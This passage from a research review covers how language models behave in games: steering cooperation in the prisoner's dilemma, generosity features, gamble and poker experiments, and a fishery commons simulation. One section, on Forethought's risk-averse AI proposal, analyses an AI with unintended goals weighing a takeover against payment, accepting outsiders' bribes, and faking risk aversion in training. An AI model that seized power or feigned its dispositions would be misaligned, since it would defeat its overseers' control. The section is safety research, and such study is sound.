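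A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it or the words it makes more likely. They can strengthen a feature called "sacrifice", for example, and see whether the model's move changes.

### A late swing towards cooperation

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Paraskevas Lekeas and Giorgos Stamatopoulos used the logit lens and steering to study models playing the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two copies of the same model played each other for 50 rounds. The prompt named the game, told each player to maximise its own total payoff, and said that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium. When they had to answer with one word, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated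 in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2 per cent.

For the lens readings, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wrote prompts with an invented record of 5 to 24 rounds of mutual defection. In Llama-3-8B, the first 24 of 32 layers favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 and dropped to 0.39 at the output. They call the rise a cooperative override and the drop a correction. The table compares the three models they examined this way. Its last column is an upper limit, calculated from the paper's measure of distance from equilibrium.

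| Model | Cooperation, one-word answers (%) | Highest lens reading | Reading at the output | Cooperation after written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 15 |

Written reasoning almost ended cooperation in Llama-3-70B and greatly reduced it in both Qwen models. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's table, Llama-3-70B has the highest output reading but cooperated least, which contradicts their claim that the readings rank the three models in the same order as their play after reasoning. They describe that model's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their scale 0 means constant defection and 2 means constant cooperation. The readings fit the one-word answers better, which makes sense because they were taken before the model had written any reasoning.

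The lens readings also fit poorly with how the larger models treat a defector. After a record of mutual defection, Llama-3-70B's reading still favoured cooperation by 0.82 to 0.18. Yet when the larger models played Llama-3-8B, which defects, both sides soon defected almost all the time. The lens prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and left out the usual chat formatting, so they may have put the model in a different state than during play.

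That change of behaviour also makes the perfect cooperation between copies look less like a fixed default, because a player that opens by cooperating and retaliates against defection will always cooperate with its copy. The prompt did not say when the game would end, and two cooperating copies earned 150 points each over 50 rounds, compared with the 50 each they would have earned by always defecting. Mutual defection, the equilibrium for a single round, is therefore a doubtful standard for good play in this game.

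The base version of Llama-3-8B showed the swing more strongly. Its reading for cooperation reached about 0.99 and stayed high up to the output, so post-training seems to have restrained an existing tendency to cooperate. This agrees with the checkpoint comparisons, in which several base models cooperated almost every time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they did not test this. They also took the base-model reading with an earlier set of prompts, which they have since replaced for the other results.

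### Steering the choice

The researchers extracted a direction from the activations at layer 22 of Llama-3-8B. Without steering, the model gave cooperation a probability of 0.39. Steering with α = −5 lowered this to 0.005, and α = 15 raised it to 0.97. The text began to break down at around α = 10 and became repetitive nonsense at 20. With clamping, the probability of cooperation rose at every step from 0.00 to 0.93 as c went from −30 to 30, and the text stayed fluent.

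Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a single direction controls the decision. That direction does affect the choice, but their control tests leave room to doubt that it is the only one that does. When they repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got three directions that nearly matched one another but were almost at right angles to the original. Clamping along these had much less effect. They also clamped along three random directions, and two of these changed the choice almost as much as the original had, lowering the probability of cooperation from 0.79 to 0.11 and from 0.86 to 0.04.

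The original direction does not seem to represent cooperation in general either. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, while a player who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other player does. Stag is the cooperative choice, but adding the "cooperation" direction pushed the model towards hare. In a coordination game and a game of matching pennies, adding it did not reliably control the model's choices.

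### The words on the options

The most informative part of the study changes the prompt one feature at a time. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, equilibrium stated | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Named, equilibrium not stated | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
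| No name, payoffs 11, 7, 3 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Options called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models kept cooperating without the game's name and with new payoffs, but removing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" ended their near-perfect cooperation and eliminated the late swing in the lens readings. The new payoffs are a weak test, because doubling every payoff and adding 1 leaves the best responses unchanged. Changing the labels is a much stronger test, because the names of the options shouldn't affect a strategic player's choice.

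Llama-3-8B complicates the explanation. Removing the game's name raised its cooperation from about 2 to 51 per cent but hardly changed its lens readings, so whatever the lens detected in this model did not determine how the model played.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the words more directly by swapping the payoffs of the two options. This made "cooperate" the selfish option, which gave the player a shorter prison sentence whatever the other player did. GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, both older models, chose "cooperate" in the first round of every game before and after the swap. Even when the prompt asked for reasoning, their responses referred to tit for tat, which opens by cooperating, and did not account for the swap.

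Ong then called the options X and Y and replaced prison terms with dollars. The models now mostly followed the payoffs and still cooperated. They chose the option that was better for both players in 75 to 100 per cent of runs before the swap and 70 to 100 per cent after it. A familiar word can therefore lead models to disregard the payoffs, but removing it does not always stop them from cooperating.

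### Is the ability suppressed or missing?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the words trigger a circuit (a group of components that together perform one computation) that suppresses an ability the models have. If so, removing the words should reveal the ability. They tested this with 48 randomly generated two-player games with options called Circle and Square.

The models did not cooperate consistently in the six social dilemmas among these 48 games, although Llama-3-8B cooperated 95 per cent of the time in one of them. They did not play the equilibria reliably either. Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium, on the paper's distance scale, in 42 per cent of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17 per cent, Llama-3-8B in 8 per cent and Llama-3-70B in none. The threshold is strict enough that a model could fail even if it usually chose the better move. In a game where both players have a dominant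 action, each must choose it about 95 per cent of the time to pass. Even so, no model came near equilibrium in the twelve games that require players to randomise.

These results are evidence against a suppressed ability in Llama-3-70B, because no hidden skill appeared once the words were gone. The evidence for one is stronger in Qwen2.5-72B. As first player, it cooperated at most 1 per cent of the time in the six random dilemmas, so it could often find the dominant action there, yet it cooperated in every round of the named game. Its response to the words may override some of that ability.

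In the games with neutral labels, the shape of the lens readings depended on which label came first in the prompt, not on the game. An early preference for "Defect" could likewise reflect something about the word or its position, so the early readings do not show that Llama-3-8B had computed the equilibrium before the late layers overrode it.

Even in games described without cooperative words, models often fail to use information they hold. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in repeated games with actions called A and B, against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical program, to estimate those probabilities from the model's activations just before it chose. If the model had played the best response to the probe's estimate,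 it would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

The probe's estimate may not reflect a belief held by the model. The opponent's probabilities are close to a simple tally of past moves, and a similar program given only the record of those moves did almost as well. Choosing the best response also required a further calculation, which the researchers did outside the model, while the model had to answer with a single letter. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards a different estimate, the models' play changed in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The link between the information and the action was therefore weak, even though the prompt contained no wording to suppress it.

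Written reasoning can strengthen this link. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model in 250 games against scripted opponents, with options called Cooperate and Defect. After each sentence of reasoning, they interrupted the model and measured the probabilities it gave to each move and each type of opponent. Against a player who always cooperates, the better move is to defect. The model gave cooperation a probability of about 73 per cent before reasoning, and gave defection 83 per cent afterwards. The share of rounds in which it recognised this opponent rose from 2 to 88 per cent, and its estimate of the opponent usually changed before its choice did.

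Reasoning made the model play worse against tit for tat. Its probability of cooperating fell from 71 to 35 per cent, although cooperation was the better plan. With the prompt's 70 per cent chance of another round, a player who returns to cooperation for good after a mutual defection earns 0 now and 3 in each later round, or 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7 points on average. Continuing to defect earns 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In 95 per cent of the rounds where the model reached the wrong conclusion about this opponent, its reasoning had earlier contained the right one. The model could find the better plan and then abandon it through further reasoning, so neither "suppressed" nor "missing" is a good description.

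Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a newer variant of the logit lens that corrects for what later layers do to the activations. In 74 per cent of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the lens readings but not in the written reasoning. The model may have been considering a danger that it did not write down. But the researchers counted any word among the top 20 candidates at each position, and a long chain of thought gives words about exploitation many chances to appear.

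### Features linked to generosity

The evidence for a shared internal cause is better in games about dividing money. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of dictator-game prompts that told it it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49 per cent of the money in the generous role, 22 per cent in the selfish role and 46 per cent with no role. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts, and kept the 2,048 with the largest differences.

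To test whether these features affected the choice, Zhang and colleagues copied their values from the selfish run into the generous run, and vice versa. Giving moved strongly in the expected direction, and most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. Changing these in the generous run cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 327 features associated with quick judgements. Generosity in this model therefore depends partly on features it also uses for harder problems. The model named an amount without writing any reasoning, so this does not mean that it deliberated.

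The researchers then combined the features into one steering direction and used it in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a partner, who decides how much to return. Without steering, the model invested 16 per cent of its money. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43 per cent, and steering away lowered it to 3 per cent. Contributions in a public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way.

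The smallest offer that the model would accept in the ultimatum game also rose, which altruism does not easily explain. A player who cared more about the proposer should accept a smaller offer. A preference for equal division would explain the rise better, and so would a general push towards larger amounts of money. To rule out a general effect on numbers, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But steering may have less effect on a puzzle because it has a correct answer. Asking the model to divide money between two accounts of its own would be a closer comparison.

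*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) found a similar but less symmetrical effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering towards altruism raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Steering away from it had little effect at low strengths, and at higher strengths the model became more generous again. In a trust game, steering towards forgiveness made the model write more forgivingly after a partner had betrayed it, but send less money. The model's explanations were therefore not a reliable measure of whether the steering had worked.

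In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered small models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by adding or subtracting single features. Adding a "sacrifice" feature in Gemma 2B brought the average probability of defection to 22 per cent, and subtracting it brought it to 69 per cent. For a feature about good and bad faith in Llama 3 8B, the figures were 47 and 75 per cent. The paper describes the 28-point gap between these figures as a fall in defection, but the unsteered model defected about 70 per cent of the time, so adding the feature lowered defection by only about 23 points. A "trust" feature, which should matter in this game, had almost no effect.

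Chojnacki labelled cooperation "green" and defection "blue", and the features for those colours also had large effects. So did a feature about the environment, and subtracting it raised defection. This could be because the model associates the environment with the word "green" rather than with cooperation. Swapping the colours would distinguish between these explanations. Chojnacki suggests that good-faith steering may work beyond the prisoner's dilemma, but did not test it in other games.

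Prompts can often produce the same changes. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared prompting with steering in Llama-3.3-70B on tasks that included deciding whether to accept an ultimatum offer. Steering often beat a simple instruction to adopt a personality, but its advantage narrowed when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

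### Cooperation without the words

A circuit that responds to "Cooperate" and "Defect" cannot by itself explain why the frontier models in Affonso's study often cooperated, because the options there had random letters as names. It also doesn't easily explain how Llama 3.3 70B played the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran. The model chose how many of its tokens to contribute, and it gave 94 per cent whether the prompt described a formal game or a community project.

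The games may explain part of the difference. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety-related stories based on games, models given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91 per cent of the time on average. Adding a story made them more cooperative. Affonso's games had no story, but most of the cooperation took place over repeated rounds, where cooperating can be the better strategy.

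A capable model may also infer the missing word. In one of Ong's transcripts, GPT-4o works out from the payoffs that option Y means cooperation. Neutral letters would then hide the word only from weaker models that don't recognise the game. A company could check this by applying the lens to its own model during a game with neutral letters. If "cooperate" appeared in the readings before the choice, and suppressing it changed the move, the model would be responding to a label it had added. If suppressing it had no effect, the cooperation would have to have another cause.

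### What steering can show about depth

If adding a direction to a model's activations changes its move, those activations can influence the move, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. It also doesn't show that the cooperation is shallow. Even a value that the model weighed carefully would affect its choices through its activations, so changing them would change those choices too.

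A better test would combine steering with changes in the payoffs. Suppose a model gives weight w to each point the other player earns, and knows that the other player will cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3w to it. If betrayal earns T points and leaves the other player with nothing, cooperation is better when

w > (T − 3)/3.

For the model to cooperate, the weight w must be above one third when T is 4 and above two thirds when T is 5. If steering raised w from 0.2 to 0.5, the model should begin to cooperate at T = 4 but continue to defect at T = 5. A direction that only made the word "Cooperate" more likely would tend to raise cooperation at both payoffs and favour the same word after the experimenter swapped the labels. None of these steering studies tested whether the effect follows such a threshold.

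## Gambles and the source of caution

A model's cautious answer to a gamble with known odds may reflect risk aversion, but it could also come from a habit of naming modest numbers or from the wording of the question. One way to tell is to check whether the model's answers are consistent, since a risk-averse player never pays more for the worse of two gambles.

### Ethical training and investment

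Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, made an early case that training a model to behave ethically makes it cautious. They asked 30 models, all now several generations old, whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. They also asked how much of $10 each would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. The answers leaned towards risk aversion, and the models that called themselves risk-loving invested more.

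The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest conduct. The original model's answers mostly described it as risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, 98 per cent of the model's answers described it as risk-averse, and this version invested the least. The trained versions also chose more conservatively when dividing money between American shares and government bonds. Instructing them to love risk did not easily undo the shift.

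Because Ouyang and colleagues compared versions of one model, the training probably caused the change, but it is less clear what changed. The asset's average gain is zero, so anyone even slightly risk-averse should invest nothing, and a risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer one amount over another. The sums invested therefore can't separate mild from strong risk aversion. In another test, the models read transcripts of company earnings calls and predicted whether each company would invest more. The average score fell from 0.124 in the original model to 0.001 in the version trained on all three qualities, whose forecasts no longer predicted actual spending. This looks more like reluctance to commit to an answer than dislike of risk, because forecasting doesn't involve choosing between gambles.

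Later evidence shows that post-training does not make every assistant cautious. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, an ordinary assistant model, chose between gambles with enormous prizes. Before any special training, it picked the safer option, which a strongly risk-averse player would want, only 2.45 per cent of the time. The prompts gave every prize and probability, so the model could compare the gambles' average payoffs, and it seems to have chosen almost entirely on that basis.

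### A game with an infinite average

The St. Petersburg game makes that comparison much harder. A player pays a fee, and someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, which happens with probability 1/2^k, the player wins 2^k dollars. Each possible toss adds 2^k × 1/2^k = 1 dollar to the average payoff, and because the number of tosses has no limit, the average is infinite. People still offer only a few dollars to play.

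If the game stops after n tosses and pays nothing when none is heads, the average payout is exactly n dollars. The table compares this average with the value of the game to a player who values money in proportion to its square root.

| Most tosses allowed (n) | Largest prize | Average payoff | Value to the square-root player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 | $2 | $1.46 |
| 5 | $32 | $5 | $3.95 |
| 10 | $1,024 | $10 | $5.47 |
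| 20 | about $1 million | $20 | $5.82 |
| 40 | about $1.1 trillion | $40 | $5.83 |
| No limit | None | Infinite | $5.83 |

Changing n distinguishes between several explanations for a low bid. A model that maximises the average should double its bid when n goes from 20 to 40. The square-root player's bid should rise at first and then barely move. A model that bids $10 out of habit would also bid $10 when n is 2, which is more than it could win.

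In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on the game with a limit of 20 tosses. Their version also pays 2^20 dollars if no heads appears, which raises the average payout from $20 to $21. They asked each question 30 times with some randomness in the model's choice of words and 10 times with none, and took each model's median bid.

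In the unlimited game, with randomness, 26 of the models named a finite sum, and the median across models was $10. In the limited game, 26 models bid exactly $21 or gave an impossible or infinite answer. Most had apparently calculated the average for this version, since the usual textbook formula gives $20.

These bids are hard to reconcile with any attitude to risk. The two games pay the same if heads comes within 20 tosses, and the unlimited game pays more otherwise, so nobody who prefers more money to less should bid more for the limited one. Yet a median of $10 means that at least 14 of the 28 models bid $10 or less for the unlimited game, and at least 12 of them must have bid more for the limited one. Doubts about whether anyone could pay a trillion-dollar prize would not justify the higher bids, because they would only make the two games about equally attractive.

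The answer format may explain some of the low bids. The prompt required "only a specific number in dollars" and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples. The median bid was $10 with randomness and $20 without it, the first two numbers on that list. A model that had worked out that the average was infinite could not easily report this in the required format and may have given a plausible figure instead.

Huang and colleagues also had the models state the game's average payoff before bidding. Most bids were still finite, and the medians were again $10 and $20. The models behaved similarly in the collective-risk game, where they identified the plan with the higher average and then followed the other one. A risk-averse player would also bid low despite knowing the average, but would not then bid $21 for the limited game.

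### Repetition, wealth and occupation

The other variations changed the player's circumstances. In one, the model had $10,000 and would play 100 times, paying the same fee each time, so it could afford at most $100 a game. About half of the models bid the full $100. A player who paid that much would usually need at least one run of 13 tails to get the $10,000 back, and the chance of such a run in 100 games is about 1.2 per cent. Models that looked careful when asked about a single game were willing to take a bet that would almost certainly lose most of their money.

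Another variation gave the model either $100 or $10,000. Huang and colleagues classed 13 models as bidding up to or beyond their wealth, 10 as responding weakly or not at all, and 5 as bidding moderately more when richer, as people do. In the last variation, the model took the role of a farm-produce sorter, a nurse or a computer manager in Washington. Only four to six of the models raised their bids steadily with the job's income.

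The researchers conclude that the models produce human-like answers without a human-like mechanism. The reversal between the two games supports this conclusion, but some of their criteria for human-like behavior are doubtful. In the test with a toss limit, a model passed only if it bid less for the limited game than for the unlimited one. The square-root player is consistent, but it values the two games within a cent of each other, so it would bid the same whole-dollar amount for both and fail. Bids that don't change with wealth can also be consistent, because one common form of risk aversion requires them.

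Huang and colleagues excluded models that could not calculate the average payoff of the original game, including Llama 3 70B, so their results cover only models that could do this calculation. In the trials without randomness, telling the remaining models to imagine being human made 23 of 112 response patterns more human-like and left 73 unchanged.

The study also tests, on a small scale, whether post-training causes caution. In three pairs of Qwen models, the version trained to follow instructions bid less than its base model in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in 5. With randomness, it bid less in 20 and more in 10. Post-training therefore tended to lower bids, as Ouyang and colleagues would expect. But most response patterns stayed in the same category, so the training seems to have changed the size of the bids more than how the models reached them.

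### Careful and bold poker players

Repeated decisions show whether a model keeps the same style when conditions change. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play Texas hold'em, a form of poker. Each player receives two private cards, and two players must place bets called the small and big blinds. Everyone then folds, matches the bet or raises before any shared cards appear. At this stage, the researchers measured participation, the share of hands in which a model voluntarily put in chips, and proactiveness, the share in which it raised.

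When six copies of the same model played together, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18 to 23 per cent of hands, and GPT-5.4 about 45 per cent. The ranges over 30 sessions of 100 hands were narrow enough to tell the styles apart. When the researchers then seated the six different models together, four hardly changed, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more careful.

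In another experiment with copies, they raised the big blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200 while every player still started with 1,000. The table shows the share of hands each model won in the first two settings, and the average change in its two measures each time the blinds rose.

| Model | Hands won among copies (%) | Hands won at mixed table (%) | Change in participation (points) | Change in proactiveness (points) |
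|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 8.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0 | 12.1 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9 | 12.9 | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8 | 19.2 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2 | 18.7 | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2 | 30.8 | −2.3 | −3.7 |

Six identical players must each win about a sixth of the hands, so the first column doesn't measure skill. The second column favours players who enter often. Rong and colleagues report how much each model gained in the hands it won but not how much it lost in the others, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4's boldness made money.

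The stability against different opponents is also less impressive than it sounds. The prompt described only the current hand, so a model had little chance to notice that its opponents played differently from copies of itself. The prompt also included no instruction to win chips.

Raising the blinds makes playing riskier, but it also makes waiting for good cards more expensive and puts more chips in each pot from the start. At the lowest level, a player at a six-seat table who folds every hand loses about 15 chips in blinds every six hands. At the highest level, the loss would be about 300 chips, almost a third of the starting stack, if the small blind stays at half the big one. The five models that withdrew may have been reacting to the larger numbers rather than correctly judging how the odds had changed.

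Gemini's play fits the definition of a default better than any other model's. It hardly changed with higher blinds, or when the researchers cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips. Most other models then entered fewer hands, while GPT-5.4 kept entering but raised less with the shortest stack. Rong and colleagues note that a steady style can mean good calibration or insensitivity to signals that should matter. Calculating the best move for a sample of the hands would show which is true of Gemini, since a careful player folds weak cards whatever its attitude to risk.

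### The same choice under another description

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford, tested whether models stay generous and patient when a task is described differently. The models played a version of the dictator game in which the player making the offer keeps everything if the other player refuses. Most of the open models tested still offered close to half, though Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing.

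Some models' offers depended heavily on their role. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45 per cent when it was the player and about 1 per cent when it advised the player, much as Araujo and Uhlig found with an older Llama. Cook and colleagues then presented the same payoffs as a currency trade, in which a trader chooses what discount to offer a large buyer. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. The researchers infer from the models' written reasoning that the new wording kept the models from recalling academic work on sharing games.

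A stable value could produce some of that change, since the same person might split a gift with a stranger but not offer a bank a discount. Giving the model an invented personality usually had much less effect than changing the wording. The personality explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 per cent in any other model's.

The patience experiment involves uncertainty more directly. Each day, a worker receives a wage offer and must either accept it permanently or collect unemployment pay and wait for another. Cook and colleagues assumed that each model was neutral towards risk and inferred its patience from the offers it accepted. But accepting an offer also replaces an uncertain income with a sure one, so a patient worker who disliked risk would settle early too. Neither impatience nor dislike of risk explains why nearly all the models sometimes accepted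 less than the unemployment pay, since waiting pays more from the first day and the worker loses nothing by it.

### The case for making AI risk-averse

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers deliberately train AIs to be cautious, as protection in case the AIs turn out to have unintended goals. An AI with such goals might try to seize power because it has nothing to lose. Developers could change that by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money, subject to safety checks. If an AI saw an even chance of taking over and cared only about how much it would get on average, it would demand more than half of everything in return for cooperating, whereas a risk-averse AI would settle for much less.

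The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion, usually shortened to CARA, which means that the AI's choices between gambles do not depend on how much it already owns. Its satisfaction with wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more caution. Thornley and MacAskill use α = 0.01 per dollar as their example. Satisfaction then approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more than $1,000.

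Suppose that the AI expects a rebellion to succeed with probability q, and expects to receive a promised payment x with probability p if it cooperates. A failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. It prefers to cooperate when p(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than q, which means

x > −100 × ln(1 − q/p).

If the AI puts its chance of success (q) at 50 per cent and its chance of being paid (p) at 51 per cent, the payment has to be about $394. Spread over time, with the future discounted by 10 per cent a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI puts the chance of being paid at 90 per cent, about $81 is enough. But if it thinks success is at least as likely as payment, no sum will be enough.

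More caution is not always safer. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394, whereas Forethought's example AI would take the chance of $394. The AI is also supposed to be cautious only with its own resources. A hedge fund's traders dislike losing their own money, but the fund can design their bonuses so that they take sensible risks with the fund's money. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying an AI in the same way.

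### Objections to the proposal

Under the formula, even a risk-averse AI would rebel if it were confident of success, so one objection is that risk aversion might only delay an attempt until it was more likely to work. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments would not restrain an extremely powerful AI, but they argue that earlier, weaker AIs could meanwhile do useful safety research or accept money to reveal that their goals were wrong.

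Outsiders could also bribe an AI that is so cheap to satisfy. The reply is that the AI would trust its developer more, and that a larger bribe could not make up for the difference. That argument works only if the AI does find its developer more credible. If it gave an outsider's promise a 60 per cent chance of being kept and its developer's a 51 per cent chance, the outsider could beat the developer's $394 offer with $200. The outsider's offer would be worth 0.6 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 0.52 to the AI, compared with about 0.50 for the developer's.

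A third difficulty is that an AI that cared directly about human welfare, and was risk-averse about it, might disobey a beneficial instruction because following it would slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill concede that payment would not fully solve this, and advise against combining CARA with an AI whose only aim is to maximise welfare. They also consider whether an AI could act risk-averse during training to keep other goals. They think this is less likely than with more complicated training targets, because risk aversion is a simple pattern and developers can check each answer by calculation. But correct answers in training can't show what the AI would do if it had a real chance to gain power.

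### From small bets to enormous ones

Developers can train models only on small gambles, but they worry about how models will choose when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* measures how well caution carries over. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on small prizes and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe option 2.45 per cent of the time. This rose to about 65 per cent after training on worked answers, and to 67 per cent when some of the training questions had several equally good options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 46 per cent. The paper reports similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen, a Gemma model and a Llama model.

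That is a large effect for such a distant test, but a safeguard that fails a third of the time is weak. The high-stakes test is also easier than it looks. With α at 0.01, all gains above about $1,000 are almost equally satisfying, so the right choice between two huge gambles is nearly always the one more likely to pay. A model could learn that rule without acquiring CARA, but the rule fails when the likelier prize is small. The example AI values a 75 per cent chance of $600 as much as a sure $138, but a model that followed the rule would choose a sure $5 over the gamble.

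The learned caution also partly carried over to gambles with computing time, lives saved and a user's money. The paper counts this as a success, but caution with a user's money could be a fault. The proposal calls for caution with the AI's own resources, and an adviser that turned down good investments for its clients would bring back the problem that Ouyang and colleagues warned about.

### Training a cautious character

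In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model a general attitude to risk instead of answers to a particular kind of question. They wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse character, which included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the formula for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). One copy of the model had a description in its prompt. A second copy answered open-ended questions about matters such as personal finance and charity without the description, and training brought its answers closer to what the first copy would have written. The researchers left choices between two options with numerical odds out of the training to use as a test.

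The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the standard menus, the Gemma models became about as risk-averse as the copies that read the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. The order reversed when the researchers changed the format, for example by placing the decision inside a larger task or replacing the odds with words like "likely". The best character-trained version of each Qwen model then gave the CARA answer 90 or 95 per cent of the time, while versions trained on the menus did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. For the Gemma models, training on the menus worked as well as character training or better. Choosing the best of twelve versions makes character training look somewhat better than it is.

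Some menu-trained models had clearly learned a format. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu and asked these models to divide a budget freely, the models often answered in the style of their training examples and put everything into the gamble.

In all four models, descriptions of the model itself worked better than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. This agrees with the evidence from Claude that advice and explanations generalize further than examples of the desired behavior. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. That would complicate Forethought's plan, in which developers pay for safety research years later, once they can judge its quality.

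The most revealing test used gambles close to the point where a CARA player is indifferent. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, that point is about $38, so the player should take a sure $39 but turn down a sure $37. A CARA player would narrowly accept the gambles in the test. The character-trained version of the largest Gemma model was too cautious every time, and it answered without calculating. It had learned to prefer safety, but not how good a gamble must be to be worth taking.

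## Sharing a commons and managing scarce resources

A gamble with stated odds tests caution in a single choice, but managing a resource takes many choices, and "conservative" can mean three things. A fisher who leaves fish in a shared lake shows restraint, which benefits everyone who fishes there. A fisher who keeps money in the bank is saving, which protects only that fisher. A fisher who never buys a better boat, though it would soon pay for itself, is underinvesting, which helps nobody. Each behavior can come from a disposition, from poor long-range planning or from a sensible response to uncertainty.

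### One month at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to twelve months. In its best-known version, the resource is a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month the players privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

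When the players take H tons in total from a full lake, the next month starts with

2 × (100 − H) tons, or 100 tons if that is less.

The lake refills completely as long as H is at most 50, so each player can take 10 tons. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and the lake recovers only to 80. The sustainable catch is then 40 tons in total, or 8 each. If each takes 20, the lake is empty after one month. Taking too little is wasteful. If each takes 6, 70 tons remain but can grow only to 100, so the group could have caught 20 tons more without affecting the next month.

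One player can still gain by overfishing. Suppose one takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers to 80 tons, so the group can catch only 30 tons in the second month, or 6 each, if the lake is to refill. Over the two months, the greedy player catches 26 tons instead of 20, and the others catch 16 each. This makes the lake a social dilemma, at least while the others also reduce their catch to refill it and do not retaliate.

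In 2024 most models used up the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, preserving it for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs across the lake and two equivalent versions about a pasture and a polluted river. Piatti and colleagues also gave the models separate problems about the resource. Scores on choosing a sustainable amount accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the resource lasted. This correlation is weak evidence that the skill made the resource last longer, because more capable models tend to do better at most things.

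Giving the players a hint provides stronger evidence. When the researchers told them the most each could take without shrinking the next month's stock, average survival rose by four months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake version with some of the same models and some newer ones. With the hint, all five models below survived the full twelve months.

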